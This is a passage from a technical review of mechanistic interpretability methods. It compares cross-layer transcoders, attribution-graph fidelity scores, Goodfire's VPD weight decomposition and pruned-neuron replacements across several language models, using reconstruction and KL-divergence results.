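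$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

Traced back from the predicted token $t$, every path ends at either a prompt token or an error term. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from prompt tokens and passes only through features:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{prompt tokens}} B_{t,e}.$$

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node $v$, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that comes directly from features or prompt tokens. The score averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the prediction:

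$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where the predicted token itself counts with a weight of 1.

Suppose the predicted token gets 60% of its input from feature A, 30% from feature B and 10% from an error term. Feature A gets 70% of its input from the prompt and the rest from errors, while feature B gets half from the prompt and half from errors. The replacement score is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.57$. The completeness score is $(0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5)/1.9$, or about 0.77.

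Longer paths lower the replacement score because errors can enter at every step. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or the prompt, completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.64 for paths of two steps and 0.41 for paths of four. Path length probably explains much of the CLT's advantage on one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". The CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and the per-layer transcoders 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, close to the replacement scores on the first prompt. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read, but the original network may use the longer ones.

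Neither score measures behaviour, because researchers compute both inside a model that already reproduces the output exactly. They never remove the error terms to see whether the prediction changes, and they can't infer this from the scores. If one error term raises a token's logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the scores count both as influence because they use absolute values, yet removing both would leave the logit unchanged. When two tokens are nearly tied, removing an error term with only 5% of the influence could change the prediction. The scores also leave out any damage that errors would do by changing attention.

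Researchers prune the graphs before reading them, so the graphs they read explain less than the full ones. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87 when the removed nodes counted as errors. The default pruning setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70.

### Sharing the active features between layers

More recent work uses these scores to compare ways of training CLTs. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Some layers are much harder to approximate than others. A CLT that kept the 10 strongest features at each layer left 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

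Zhuo and colleagues' method ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the 360 strongest for each token, so harder layers can use more features than easier ones. The table compares it with three alternatives, all with 32,768 features per layer. Per-Layer TopK is the version with 10 features at each layer. Despite its name, it is still a CLT, and its features write to later layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects the active features across all layers and all tokens in a training batch, then uses fixed thresholds after training.

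| Version | Active features | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The two graph scores are averages over 100 prompts, chosen much as Ameisen and colleagues chose theirs. For each prompt, the original model had to predict the next token correctly but with a probability below about 82%, and that token had to be fairly rare and not already in the passage.

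The JumpReLU version has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around the error terms. Interpreting a replacement score, like a fidelity score, therefore requires knowing the L0.

Zhuo and colleagues compare reconstruction, graph scores and training speed, but not KL divergence or top-1 agreement, so the improvement from 0.577 to 0.617 also doesn't show that the full replacement model behaves more like Qwen. Cross-Layer TopK reconstructs 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK, but the last nine worse, by up to 2.2 percentage points. In the transcoder-adapter experiment without a bridging loss, errors in the final layers raised the KL most. If the same is true here, the KL could rise even as the average reconstruction and both graph scores improve.

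*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Those CLTs explain 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so a graph can look almost complete when a fifth or more of that variance is missing. Much of the missing output probably points in directions that the features on the graph don't read. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they treat reconstruction error as a proxy.

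### Changing both models and comparing the effects

The local replacement model always matches the original on an unaltered prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing something inside the model. If the graph describes the original's mechanism, a change should have the effects the graph predicts. They call this property mechanistic faithfulness.

In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete "calc: 36+59=". The graph showed one group of features computing the final digit and another estimating the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact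 numbers.

They also tested 18L more systematically on 20 prompts, switching off every feature in each graph one at a time. A feature's influence on another feature in the graph predicted how much that other feature would change, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Influence also predicted the KL divergence from switching a feature off better than the feature's activation or its direct connection to the output did.

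To test the local replacement model as a whole, Anthropic's researchers made the same change in it and in the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36, so most of the mismatch at that layer was in direction rather than size. The match became much worse over the following layers.

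Larger CLTs matched the original's top token more often but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and much worse at predicting their size after several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation causes the errors in size, because the local model, unlike the original, can't rescale its residual stream after a change. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction.

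Some of the successful predictions were nearly guaranteed. With attention frozen, changing a feature alters the features it connects to directly by almost exactly the amount the graph predicts. The informative predictions are those about effects two or more steps away. In the case studies, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. They also usually chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. The tests therefore support the broad outline of a mechanism better than the exact strengths of its connections.

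### Why another study found 98.7% agreement

The replacement models in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* appear far more accurate than Anthropic's. They use a separate transcoder for each MLP in four Qwen-3 models. Across three stages of 50 prompts each, the top token matched the original model's on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%) for the smallest and 14-billion-parameter models, and on 146 (97.3%) for the two sizes in between. The KL divergence over the top 100 logits was 0.0004 nats for the smallest model and at most 0.0026 for the others.

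| | Full replacement of 18L | Local replacement of 18L | Agent-memory check, smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | CLT for 17 MLPs | CLT for 17 MLPs | Separate transcoders for 28 MLPs |
| Prompts | Random text; original correct but under 80% confident | One prompt at a time | Memory tasks, stopped just before the answer |
| Attention and normalisation | Recomputed | Frozen | Not specified for the check |
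| Error terms | None | Added | Not specified for the check |
| Top-1 agreement | 50% | 100% by construction | 98.7% |

Better transcoders are an unlikely explanation. The transcoders for the smallest Qwen model had about 4.6 million features in total, less than half as many as the largest CLT for 18L. They were also per-layer transcoders, which agreed with the original model less often than CLTs did in Anthropic's tests. Using only the top 100 logits doesn't explain the gap either, because it affects the KL but not the top token.

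The prompts probably account for some of the difference. Each one gives the model a specific task and stops just before the answer. In one of the three stages, the model chooses among only four words: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. If the original model is nearly certain of its answers, that alone would raise the agreement. Anthropic's filter removed such cases. But the other two stages ask for a fact or an answer in the model's own words, so easy prompts may not fully explain the almost perfect agreement.

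Freezing attention would also help, because errors at earlier tokens couldn't change where the model attends. But the transcoders' errors would still build up from one MLP to the next.

Error terms could explain the whole result. The local replacement model used to trace circuits has frozen attention, frozen normalisation and an error term for each MLP. The description of the fidelity check refers only to "the replacement model" and doesn't specify whether the error terms were left out. If they were included, the replacement model should match the original exactly apart from rounding. All the experiments ran in bfloat16, so rounding could account for a few mismatches in 150 and a very small KL. The sparser transcoders, used on the smallest and largest models, also scored at least as well as the denser ones used on the middle sizes. This would be slightly surprising if the score depended on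 the transcoders' accuracy, though differences between the models could also explain it.

If the error terms were present, the check effectively compared the model with itself, so it could not serve its purpose of ruling out a poor transcoder as the reason for the missing circuits in the smallest model. The researchers could settle this by repeating the check with untrained transcoders and recalculated error terms. If agreement stayed near 98.7%, it would not depend on what the transcoders had learned. To get a score comparable with Anthropic's 50%, the researchers would need to remove the error terms, let attention and normalisation run normally, and test on prompts chosen by the same filter Anthropic used.

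## Goodfire's four-layer model: three ways of feeding the replacements

When researchers replace every MLP at once, each replacement can read either the original model's residual stream or a stream that earlier replacements have changed, as in Anthropic's full replacement model. Goodfire's researchers tried both in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and found that transcoders trained for one kind of input can fail badly on the other. One set raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when reading the original stream, but by about 3 nats when reading the changed one.

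Goodfire used a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which it had trained on part of the Pile. The model is small enough that training a separate set of replacements for each kind of input is practical.

### Splitting the weights into parts

The transcoders served as a comparison for Goodfire's own method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which breaks up a network's weights instead of approximating its activations. VPD writes each weight matrix as

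$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix that maps an input to $u_c$ scaled by the input's dot product with $v_c$. $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave out, and training keeps it small. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* illustrates the aim with two facts that a model's weights might store: Paris is the capital of France, and the sky is blue. On a prompt that needs only one of these facts, removing the weights for the other should not change the output.

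A second network, trained alongside the parts, predicts how much each part matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfire calls this the part's causal importance. The researchers split all 24 of the model's attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 parts have an importance above 0 at each token.

To run the model with these parts, the researchers multiply each one by a mask,

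$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $g_c$ is its importance and $r_c$ is any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A part with an importance of 0 can be at any strength, and the output should be the same whatever strength the researchers choose. During training, they choose some values of $r_c$ at random and search for others that raise the KL divergence as much as possible.

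The network that predicts importance is much bigger than the model. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters. It also receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at every token position, so the parts it selects in the first layer can depend on what the original model computed in the last layer. A transcoder's encoder receives only the input to its own layer.

### Three ways of counting

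In the main comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and plotted the loss increase against sparsity. They compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and CLTs, both trained in the usual way to match MLP outputs. The researchers measured sparsity in three ways because a transcoder feature and a VPD part aren't the same kind of object.

The first count is the number of active features per layer for transcoders, or active parts per weight matrix for VPD.

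The second is the number that contribute to one MLP's output. This raises VPD's count, because each MLP has two matrices, and the CLT's, because a CLT feature can write to several layers. With 16 active features at each layer, a per-layer transcoder uses 16 to reconstruct an MLP's output. A CLT uses 16 for the first MLP and 64 for the fourth, with an average of 40 across the four MLPs.

The third is the total number of parameters in the active pieces. In this model, a per-layer transcoder feature has 1,536 parameters, half for reading and half for writing. A VPD part in an MLP matrix has 3,840, because one of its two vectors covers all 3,072 of the MLP's neurons. A CLT feature has between 1,536 and 3,840, depending on how many layers it writes to.

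In all three comparisons, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity. The researchers also plotted a line for zero ablation of all four MLPs.

The comparison favours VPD in several ways. VPD was trained on the model's final output, which is close to what the loss increase measures, while the transcoders were trained on activations. VPD's batch size and number of steps also imply that it trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. None of the three counts includes the network that chooses the parts.

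To remove the difference in objectives, the researchers trained new transcoders to minimize the KL divergence from the original model's output. They then had to decide what input to give each transcoder during training.

### Single-layer, clean-input and error-propagating tests

They used three protocols, both for training and for testing:

- **Single-layer:** replace one MLP at a time and average the results over the four layers.
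- **Clean-input:** replace all four MLPs, but give each replacement the activations that the original model has at that layer.
- **Error-propagating:** replace all four MLPs and let each replacement read the stream as the earlier replacements have left it.

The clean-input protocol removes only the extra error caused by changed inputs. Each replacement still adds its own error to the residual stream, which attention then takes as input.

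If every replacement copied its MLP exactly, the stream would not change and the loss would not increase under any of the three protocols. Large differences in loss increase between the protocols are therefore a sign that the replacements don't compute what the MLPs compute.

A simple example shows how a replacement can do well under only one protocol. Suppose the stream is a single number, starting at 0. The first MLP adds 1 and the second adds twice its input, so the stream ends at 3. The first transcoder adds only 0.8. The table shows where the stream ends with two different transcoders for the second MLP. One is an exact copy. The other was trained under the error-propagating protocol to bring the final value back to 3, and learned to multiply its input by 2.75.

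| Second transcoder | Error-propagating | Clean-input | Only the second MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy (input × 2) | 2.40 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| Trained on the output (input × 2.75) | 3.00 | 3.55 | 3.75 |

The trained transcoder scores perfectly under its own protocol, although it does not reproduce what the second MLP does. The exact copy scores worse under that protocol because it does not correct the first transcoder's error.

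### Good scores under one protocol only

Goodfire's transcoders behaved much the same way. The table lists loss increases, in nats, for per-layer transcoders with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer.

| Training protocol | Loss increase under the same protocol | Loss increase in a different test |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
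| Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four replaced) |

An increase of 0.18 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens by 16%, and an increase of 2.9 nats lowers it by 94%. CLTs showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a transcoder trained under the error-propagating protocol learns both to approximate its own MLP and to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders.

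Unfamiliar inputs probably don't fully explain why the clean-input transcoders failed. The single-layer transcoders had never read a changed stream in training either, yet inserting all four raised the loss by at most 0.99 nats. If they read the changed stream in that test, as seems likely, then training the four clean-input transcoders together made them much worse at handling changed inputs, presumably because each came to rely on the others making particular errors.

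The clean-input protocol also makes a low loss easier to reach. The transcoder at the fourth layer reads the original model's stream, so it has the information needed to correct errors from the first three transcoders. This may be why the best clean-input result (0.18) is lower than the best error-propagating one (0.32). But a clean-input replacement can't run by itself, because the original model has to supply its inputs.

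VPD's loss increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 nats under all three protocols. Goodfire's researchers give two reasons for this stability. VPD trains with random subsets of the matrices masked, so its training covers many patterns of partial replacement. Its parts also add up to the original weights, apart from $\Delta$, and feed into the model's own neurons, so the masked MLP does part of the original computation instead of imitating it with a different function.

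However, VPD no longer beat the transcoders on loss. Transcoders trained for the clean-input protocol, with 16 active features per layer, raised the loss by 0.23 nats under that protocol, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. The researchers regard this as the expected downside of faithfulness, since a replacement that compensates for a particular pattern of errors will do better when that pattern occurs.

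VPD's loss increase was about the same for one replaced MLP as for four, which is also a little odd. Replacing four should usually do more damage. If the four errors are small and independent, their squared lengths add, so the KL should be about four times as high as for one. The single-layer transcoders come close to this, with a loss increase roughly four to five times as large for four MLPs as for one. VPD's errors in different layers may partly cancel, which would be a form of compensation, or they may be too large for the approximation to hold.

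Training on the output also made the transcoders' features less reproducible. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds, matched each feature to the most similar one in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained on activations and 0.44 when trained on the KL, while CLTs fell from 0.61 to 0.35. VPD's vectors scored about 0.5. Braun and colleagues found the same problem with end-to-end SAEs. Goodfire's researchers aren't sure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions.

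### Small losses and large shares of compute

The researchers also ran the model with all 24 matrices split into parts, including those in the attention layers, and left out $\Delta$. The results depend on which parts are on. The share of compute comes from the model's own training curve. The third column gives the fall in the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens.

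| Parts switched on | Loss | Fall in probability | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | – | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 1% | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 12% | 26.9% |
| Only needed parts (importance above 0) | 2.94 | 21% | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 27% | 8.0% |

An increase of 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing over a sixth of the training compute because the model was improving so slowly by the end. It trained for 100,000 steps on about 52 billion tokens, nearly 800 per parameter, and the last 17,600 steps lowered its loss by only about 0.01. Readers can't check this figure from the published losses because they are rounded to two decimal places, so the real gap between 2.71 and 2.72 could be anything up to 0.02.

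Running all the parts is almost the same as running the original model, because adding $\Delta$ back would reproduce the original weights exactly. The 82.4% therefore measures how much the parts capture when about 10,000 of them are available at every token. It doesn't show that the method can pick out the few that matter. The fourth row is more relevant to explaining a prediction with only the 205 or so parts it needs. In that row, the model predicts text about as well as it did at step 11,800.

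Setting the unneeded parts to random strengths gives a lower loss than switching them off, because it leaves them at half strength on average and so keeps the weights closer to the original network's.

Goodfire's researchers could have trained on the score obtained with only the needed parts. They report that this easily produces nearly perfect scores, but that such scores wouldn't mean the parts captured more of the model's computation. A large network that sees all the model's activations could choose whichever combination of parts happens to produce the right output.

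Goodfire considers VPD's results good compared with those for GPT-4's autoencoder. VPD recovered between 8% and 27% of the compute with the whole model decomposed, while the autoencoder recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer. But Goodfire warns that this comparison assumes the two models were about equally close to the best use of their training compute. For a small model trained for as long as Goodfire's, a small increase in loss corresponds to a large drop in the share of compute recovered, so the percentages are a poor basis for ranking the two methods.

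### Switching on the parts that shouldn't matter

A run with only the needed parts on can miss serious faults. Suppose one part raises a token's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Turning both off leaves the logit unchanged, so both seem unneeded, but turning off only one moves it by 2. VPD requires unneeded parts to be removable in any combination, so it would have to count both as needed.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more extreme example. Someone could invent a separate part for each training text, built to reproduce the original's output on that text, and mark it as needed only there. One more part, never marked as needed, would make the parts sum to the original weights. With only the needed parts on, this decomposition would have a KL of zero on the training data, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. Switching on some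 of the unneeded parts would interfere with the output, which would expose the problem.

The same rule should stop VPD from splitting one general mechanism into many narrow parts. When the researchers trained versions with between half and four times the usual number of parts, about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use each time (counted slightly differently from the figure above). Transcoders used nearly all their features, whatever the dictionary size.

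To test the rule, the researchers search for the most damaging strengths. They calculate how the KL changes with each $r_c$, move every $r_c$ slightly in the direction that raises the KL, keep the values between 0 and 1, and repeat. Parts with an importance of 1 stay on throughout. The test uses 128 passages of 512 tokens, and each part has the same $r_c$ in every passage.

| Steps of the search | KL from the original (nats) |
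|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing evenly among the vocabulary's 50,277 tokens would give a KL of at most 10.8 nats, so by 160 steps the altered model is doing worse than even guessing. For scale, the web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a KL of about 67.2 when all the weight matrices are set to zero.

Each value in the table is a lower limit on the worst case, since a longer or better search could find more damaging strengths. The researchers call their current method relatively primitive. But training against such a search helps. In earlier versions without this training, they could find strengths that made the model do worse than random guessing.

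### Why Goodfire doesn't demand full robustness

The main argument against requiring the output to be preserved under every combination is that interference can make a correct decomposition fail. In theoretical models of superposition, a layer contains more circuits than neurons. The circuits that a given input doesn't use each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. For example, if 1,000 idle circuits each add 0.01 to a logit with a random sign, the total is typically about 0.3. A search could switch off only the negative ones, which would bring the total to about 5. A decomposition that correctly treats these circuits as idle would then fail the test.

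The researchers reduce this problem by using the same $r_c$ in every passage. Strengths tuned to the noise in one passage should do little harm in others, but a systematic fault should appear in many. Ideally, they would use the same strengths for the whole dataset, but that would take too much computation during training.

The test may also be too strict because it treats every rank-one part separately. If a mechanism consists of two parts, the search can switch one off and leave the other on, whereas anyone who thought of them as one mechanism would switch both together.

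They admit they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest deciding by which changes people would really make. For example, someone might remove the parts that a model needs for biology. The model should then behave as before on other subjects, but it doesn't matter much if some finely tuned combination of other parts would break it. Too little robustness would also keep researchers from combining explanations of single predictions into an account of the whole model, which works only if the parts needed for one text don't disrupt the output on another.

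A KL of 40.2 is still not acceptable. The researchers describe the decomposition as less robust than they would like and suspect that much higher robustness is possible. It's unclear how much of the damage comes from harmless noise. The search could adjust at least 38,912 values to fit only 65,536 tokens, so it may have overfit to those passages. Applying the same strengths to new text would help settle this. If the KL stayed near 40, the fault would be systematic, and if it fell sharply, most of the damage would come from overfitting.

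It is also unclear whether VPD works in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. They showed a language model four texts on which one part was active and a fifth from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For Gemma, the language model was right 20% of the time with VPD's parts, the same as guessing, and 62% with parts from their own method. But on a similar test of Goodfire's small model, VPD's parts had done about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

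Cao and colleagues think the problem is partly that VPD learns from the model's final output, so in a deep network the training signal has to pass through many later layers. Their method trains on the output of the matrix itself. Adding the same objective to VPD made its parts easier to interpret, though still harder than those from their method. Because they developed a rival method, they may not have tuned VPD as well as Goodfire would have.

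## Pruned neurons against transcoders: lower KL with worse reconstruction

Replacing an MLP with a transcoder should work better than keeping a few of the MLP's own neurons, and early comparisons suggested that it does. In their test with a war's dates, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the units whose activations varied most. Transcoder features did better than neurons when fewer than 24 units were kept. Ameisen and colleagues also found that transcoders clearly outperformed thresholded neurons.

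In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski made the comparison more favorable to neurons by choosing a new set of neurons for every token and training a small correction to the result. The neurons then preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders did, even when they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

### Keeping the most active neurons

The models in the study come from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and have gated MLPs, which compute

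$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,a, \qquad a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i.$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two different linear functions of the input, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that is near zero when $g_i$ is very negative and close to $g_i$ when $g_i$ is large. The product $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, which adds $a_i$ times column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the MLP's output. A neuron's activation is close to zero on most tokens, but occasionally it is strongly positive or strongly negative. Different input directions produce these two kinds of large activation, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat them as separate units.

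The pruned MLP keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values at each token and sets the rest to zero, where $k$ is 32, 64 or 128. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so a $k$ of 64 keeps 0.6% of them. Finding the largest activations still requires calculating all of them, so pruning makes the explanation shorter but doesn't save computation.

If $y$ is the pruned MLP's output, the four versions are:

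| Version | Output spliced in |
|---|---|
| No correction | $y$ |
| Linear map | $W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$ |
| Linear map and skip connection | $W_{\text{recon}}\,y + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$ |
| Linear map, skip connection and rank-one terms | As above, plus a learned rank-one term for each active neuron |

$W_{\text{recon}}$ starts as the identity matrix, so training begins from plain pruning. The map changes only the neurons' output vectors, so each remaining neuron activates exactly as it does in the original when given the same input. The map is small, with 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder with 262,144 features has 1.3 billion weights, about 17 times as many as the MLP it replaces.

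Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections for 10,000 steps on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They minimised each layer's FVU together with the KL divergence from the original model, scaling the KL to match the FVU as Karvonen did. They tested the neurons and the transcoders on 200 batches of FineWeb, leaving the first two positions out of the scores.

### Lower KL at a higher FVU

The linear map lowered the FVU by far the most, in every model and at every $k$. The skip connection lowered it further, and the rank-one terms added little or nothing. With only the linear map, the pruned neurons reconstructed worse than the transcoders (higher FVU) but preserved predictions substantially better (lower KL). With the skip connection as well, they had a lower FVU than the transcoders and still a substantially lower KL, though the skip connection adds a dense term that no neuron describes.

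The skip connection and the rank-one terms improved the FVU without lowering the KL. All three trained versions had the same objective, so this is good evidence that reconstruction can improve without bringing the network's behaviour closer to the original's. Either the predictions hardly depend on what the skip connection adds, or the linear maps had already made up for its absence.

Within one kind of approximation, reconstruction error and KL often rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and KL when they varied the size of their SAEs and kept L0, the number of active features, fixed. The pattern broke down in some cases, such as when they changed L0 after training.

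### How a larger error can do less harm

Suppose an MLP's output has two coordinates. Over a dataset, the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, for a total of 10. The later layers add 0.1 times the first coordinate and 2 times the second to the logit of one token. The original model gives that token and one other a probability of 0.5 each. The table compares two replacements that make errors of the same size at every position.

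| Replacement | Error | FVU | Change in logit | New probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned neurons | 2 in the first coordinate | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| Transcoder | 1 in the second coordinate | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

The pruned neurons have four times the transcoder's FVU but only about 1% of its KL. The KL depends on how far the logits move. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that for small changes, the KL is at most half the squared change in the logits.

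Squared error favours the transcoder's solution here because most of the variance is in the first coordinate. Training partly on KL would favour getting the second coordinate right. Real networks also have directions like the first coordinate, such as the one Braun and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

### Gemma's normalisation after the MLP

Without a correction, the pruned neurons had an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this is probably because Gemma 3 models normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream.

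Pruning usually makes the output shorter, and normalisation then scales it back to full length, along with any errors it contains. For example, suppose the true output has length 1 and the mean output is zero. Suppose also that the output of the neurons kept after pruning is at right angles to the part that is missing, and has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the true output. The squared error is $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$ without normalisation and $2 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ with it, so normalisation raises the FVU from below 1 to above 1.

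The trained versions may avoid the problem because the linear map can change the output's direction and $b$ can restore the average contribution of the missing neurons. Multiplying the pruned output by a constant wouldn't help, because normalisation would undo it.

Normalisation also makes it hard to compare the FVU of different transcoders. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models on MLP outputs taken after normalisation, which also rescales each coordinate by a learned weight. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders have a different target, so an FVU of 0.15 doesn't mean the same thing for both. KL avoids this problem because it is measured at the end of the network. At similar L0, though, transcoders for Gemma 3 had a higher KL than those for Llama and Qwen, which Shabalin and Piotrowski also attribute to the extra normalisation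 step.

### Whether the transcoders had the same chance

The neuron corrections had several advantages. They were trained partly on KL, one of the test scores, and on text from the same collection as the test text. McDougall and colleagues trained on squared error with a sparsity penalty and fine-tuned only a few of their models on KL. The combination of per-layer FVU and a single KL suggests that the neuron corrections for all layers were trained together. If so, later maps could also learn to compensate for errors from earlier ones, as Goodfire's transcoders did.

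*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* dealt with the same imbalance by retraining its transcoders on KL, but Shabalin and Piotrowski have no equivalent control. Putting the same linear map after each transcoder and training it the same way would provide one and take little compute. Karvonen tried something similar with a finished SAE on Gemma 2 2B. A small linear correction to its output gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE itself. He also expected KL fine-tuning to make replacement models like Anthropic's more faithful. The transcoders in this comparison would probably have improved too, though it's unclear whether they would have matched the pruned neurons.

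KL training may not fully explain the pruned neurons' lower KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that the transcoders had a higher KL than any of the neuron versions. Taken literally, this includes the uncorrected neurons, which had no extra training. Pruned neurons may also be more robust to changed inputs, because they compute their activations with the original weights.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared several transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. They didn't train any of their own transcoders on KL. They initialized one transcoder's encoder with the neurons' input directions. In another, a feature could be active only when its "parent" neuron was among the most active neurons. A third had an extra loss that pulled each feature towards a combination of four neurons.

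| Transcoder | Active features | FVU at layer 22 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Encoder started at neurons | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Each feature tied to a neuron | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 |
| Features pulled towards four neurons | 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 |
| Gemma Scope 2, sparser | 47 | 0.156 (different target) | 4.59 |
| Gemma Scope 2, denser | 154 | 0.106 (different target) | 1.23 |

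With 32 active features, initializing the encoder at the neurons gave a 10% lower KL and a 7% higher FVU than ordinary training, so the two measures can disagree even without training on KL. But the version with the extra loss did worse on both, so making features more like neurons doesn't reliably lower the KL. The KL values look too high for a single replaced layer and probably come from replacing all 34 MLPs. If so, the FVU at layer 22 may not represent the other layers, and such a small reversal is weak evidence that the measures disagree.

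The difference between the transcoders is much larger. The sparser Gemma Scope transcoder has over three times the KL of the ordinary one with 32 active features, despite using more features. Part of the reason may be that Shabalin and Piotrowski ran this test on text from the dataset they used to train their own transcoders. Still, the pruned neurons' lower KL than Gemma Scope's transcoders doesn't show that neurons would beat the best transcoder someone could train.

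### Whether the extra features matter

Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that part of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The KL results show only that the transcoders' errors do more harm, which could happen even if everything the transcoders had learned was useful.

Neuron features, whose input and output vectors both closely match those of a single neuron, provide more direct evidence. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different random seeds, shared only about 22,000 features. That is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer when positive and negative activations count separately. Many of the other features stayed close to their random starting values. But with a different training method that used JumpReLU and 262,144 features, about 67,000 features reappeared and only 13,000 were neuron features, so a feature that matches no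 neuron isn't necessarily arbitrary.

They also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which relies heavily on 28 neurons at layer 18. Zeroing those neurons lowers accuracy from about 94% to 24%. One transcoder has 87 features that write in the same directions, of which 63 closely match neurons and 24 don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output:

| Features removed | Addition accuracy |
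|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 that don't match neurons | No noticeable change |
| The 63 that match neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They regard the 24 features as artefacts of incomplete training, but removing all 87 lowers accuracy by 45 points more than removing the other 63. If the 24 were irrelevant, the two removals should do about the same damage. The 24 may therefore carry information that the 63 usually supply as well, so losing them matters only when the 63 are also gone.

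### Where transcoders still do better

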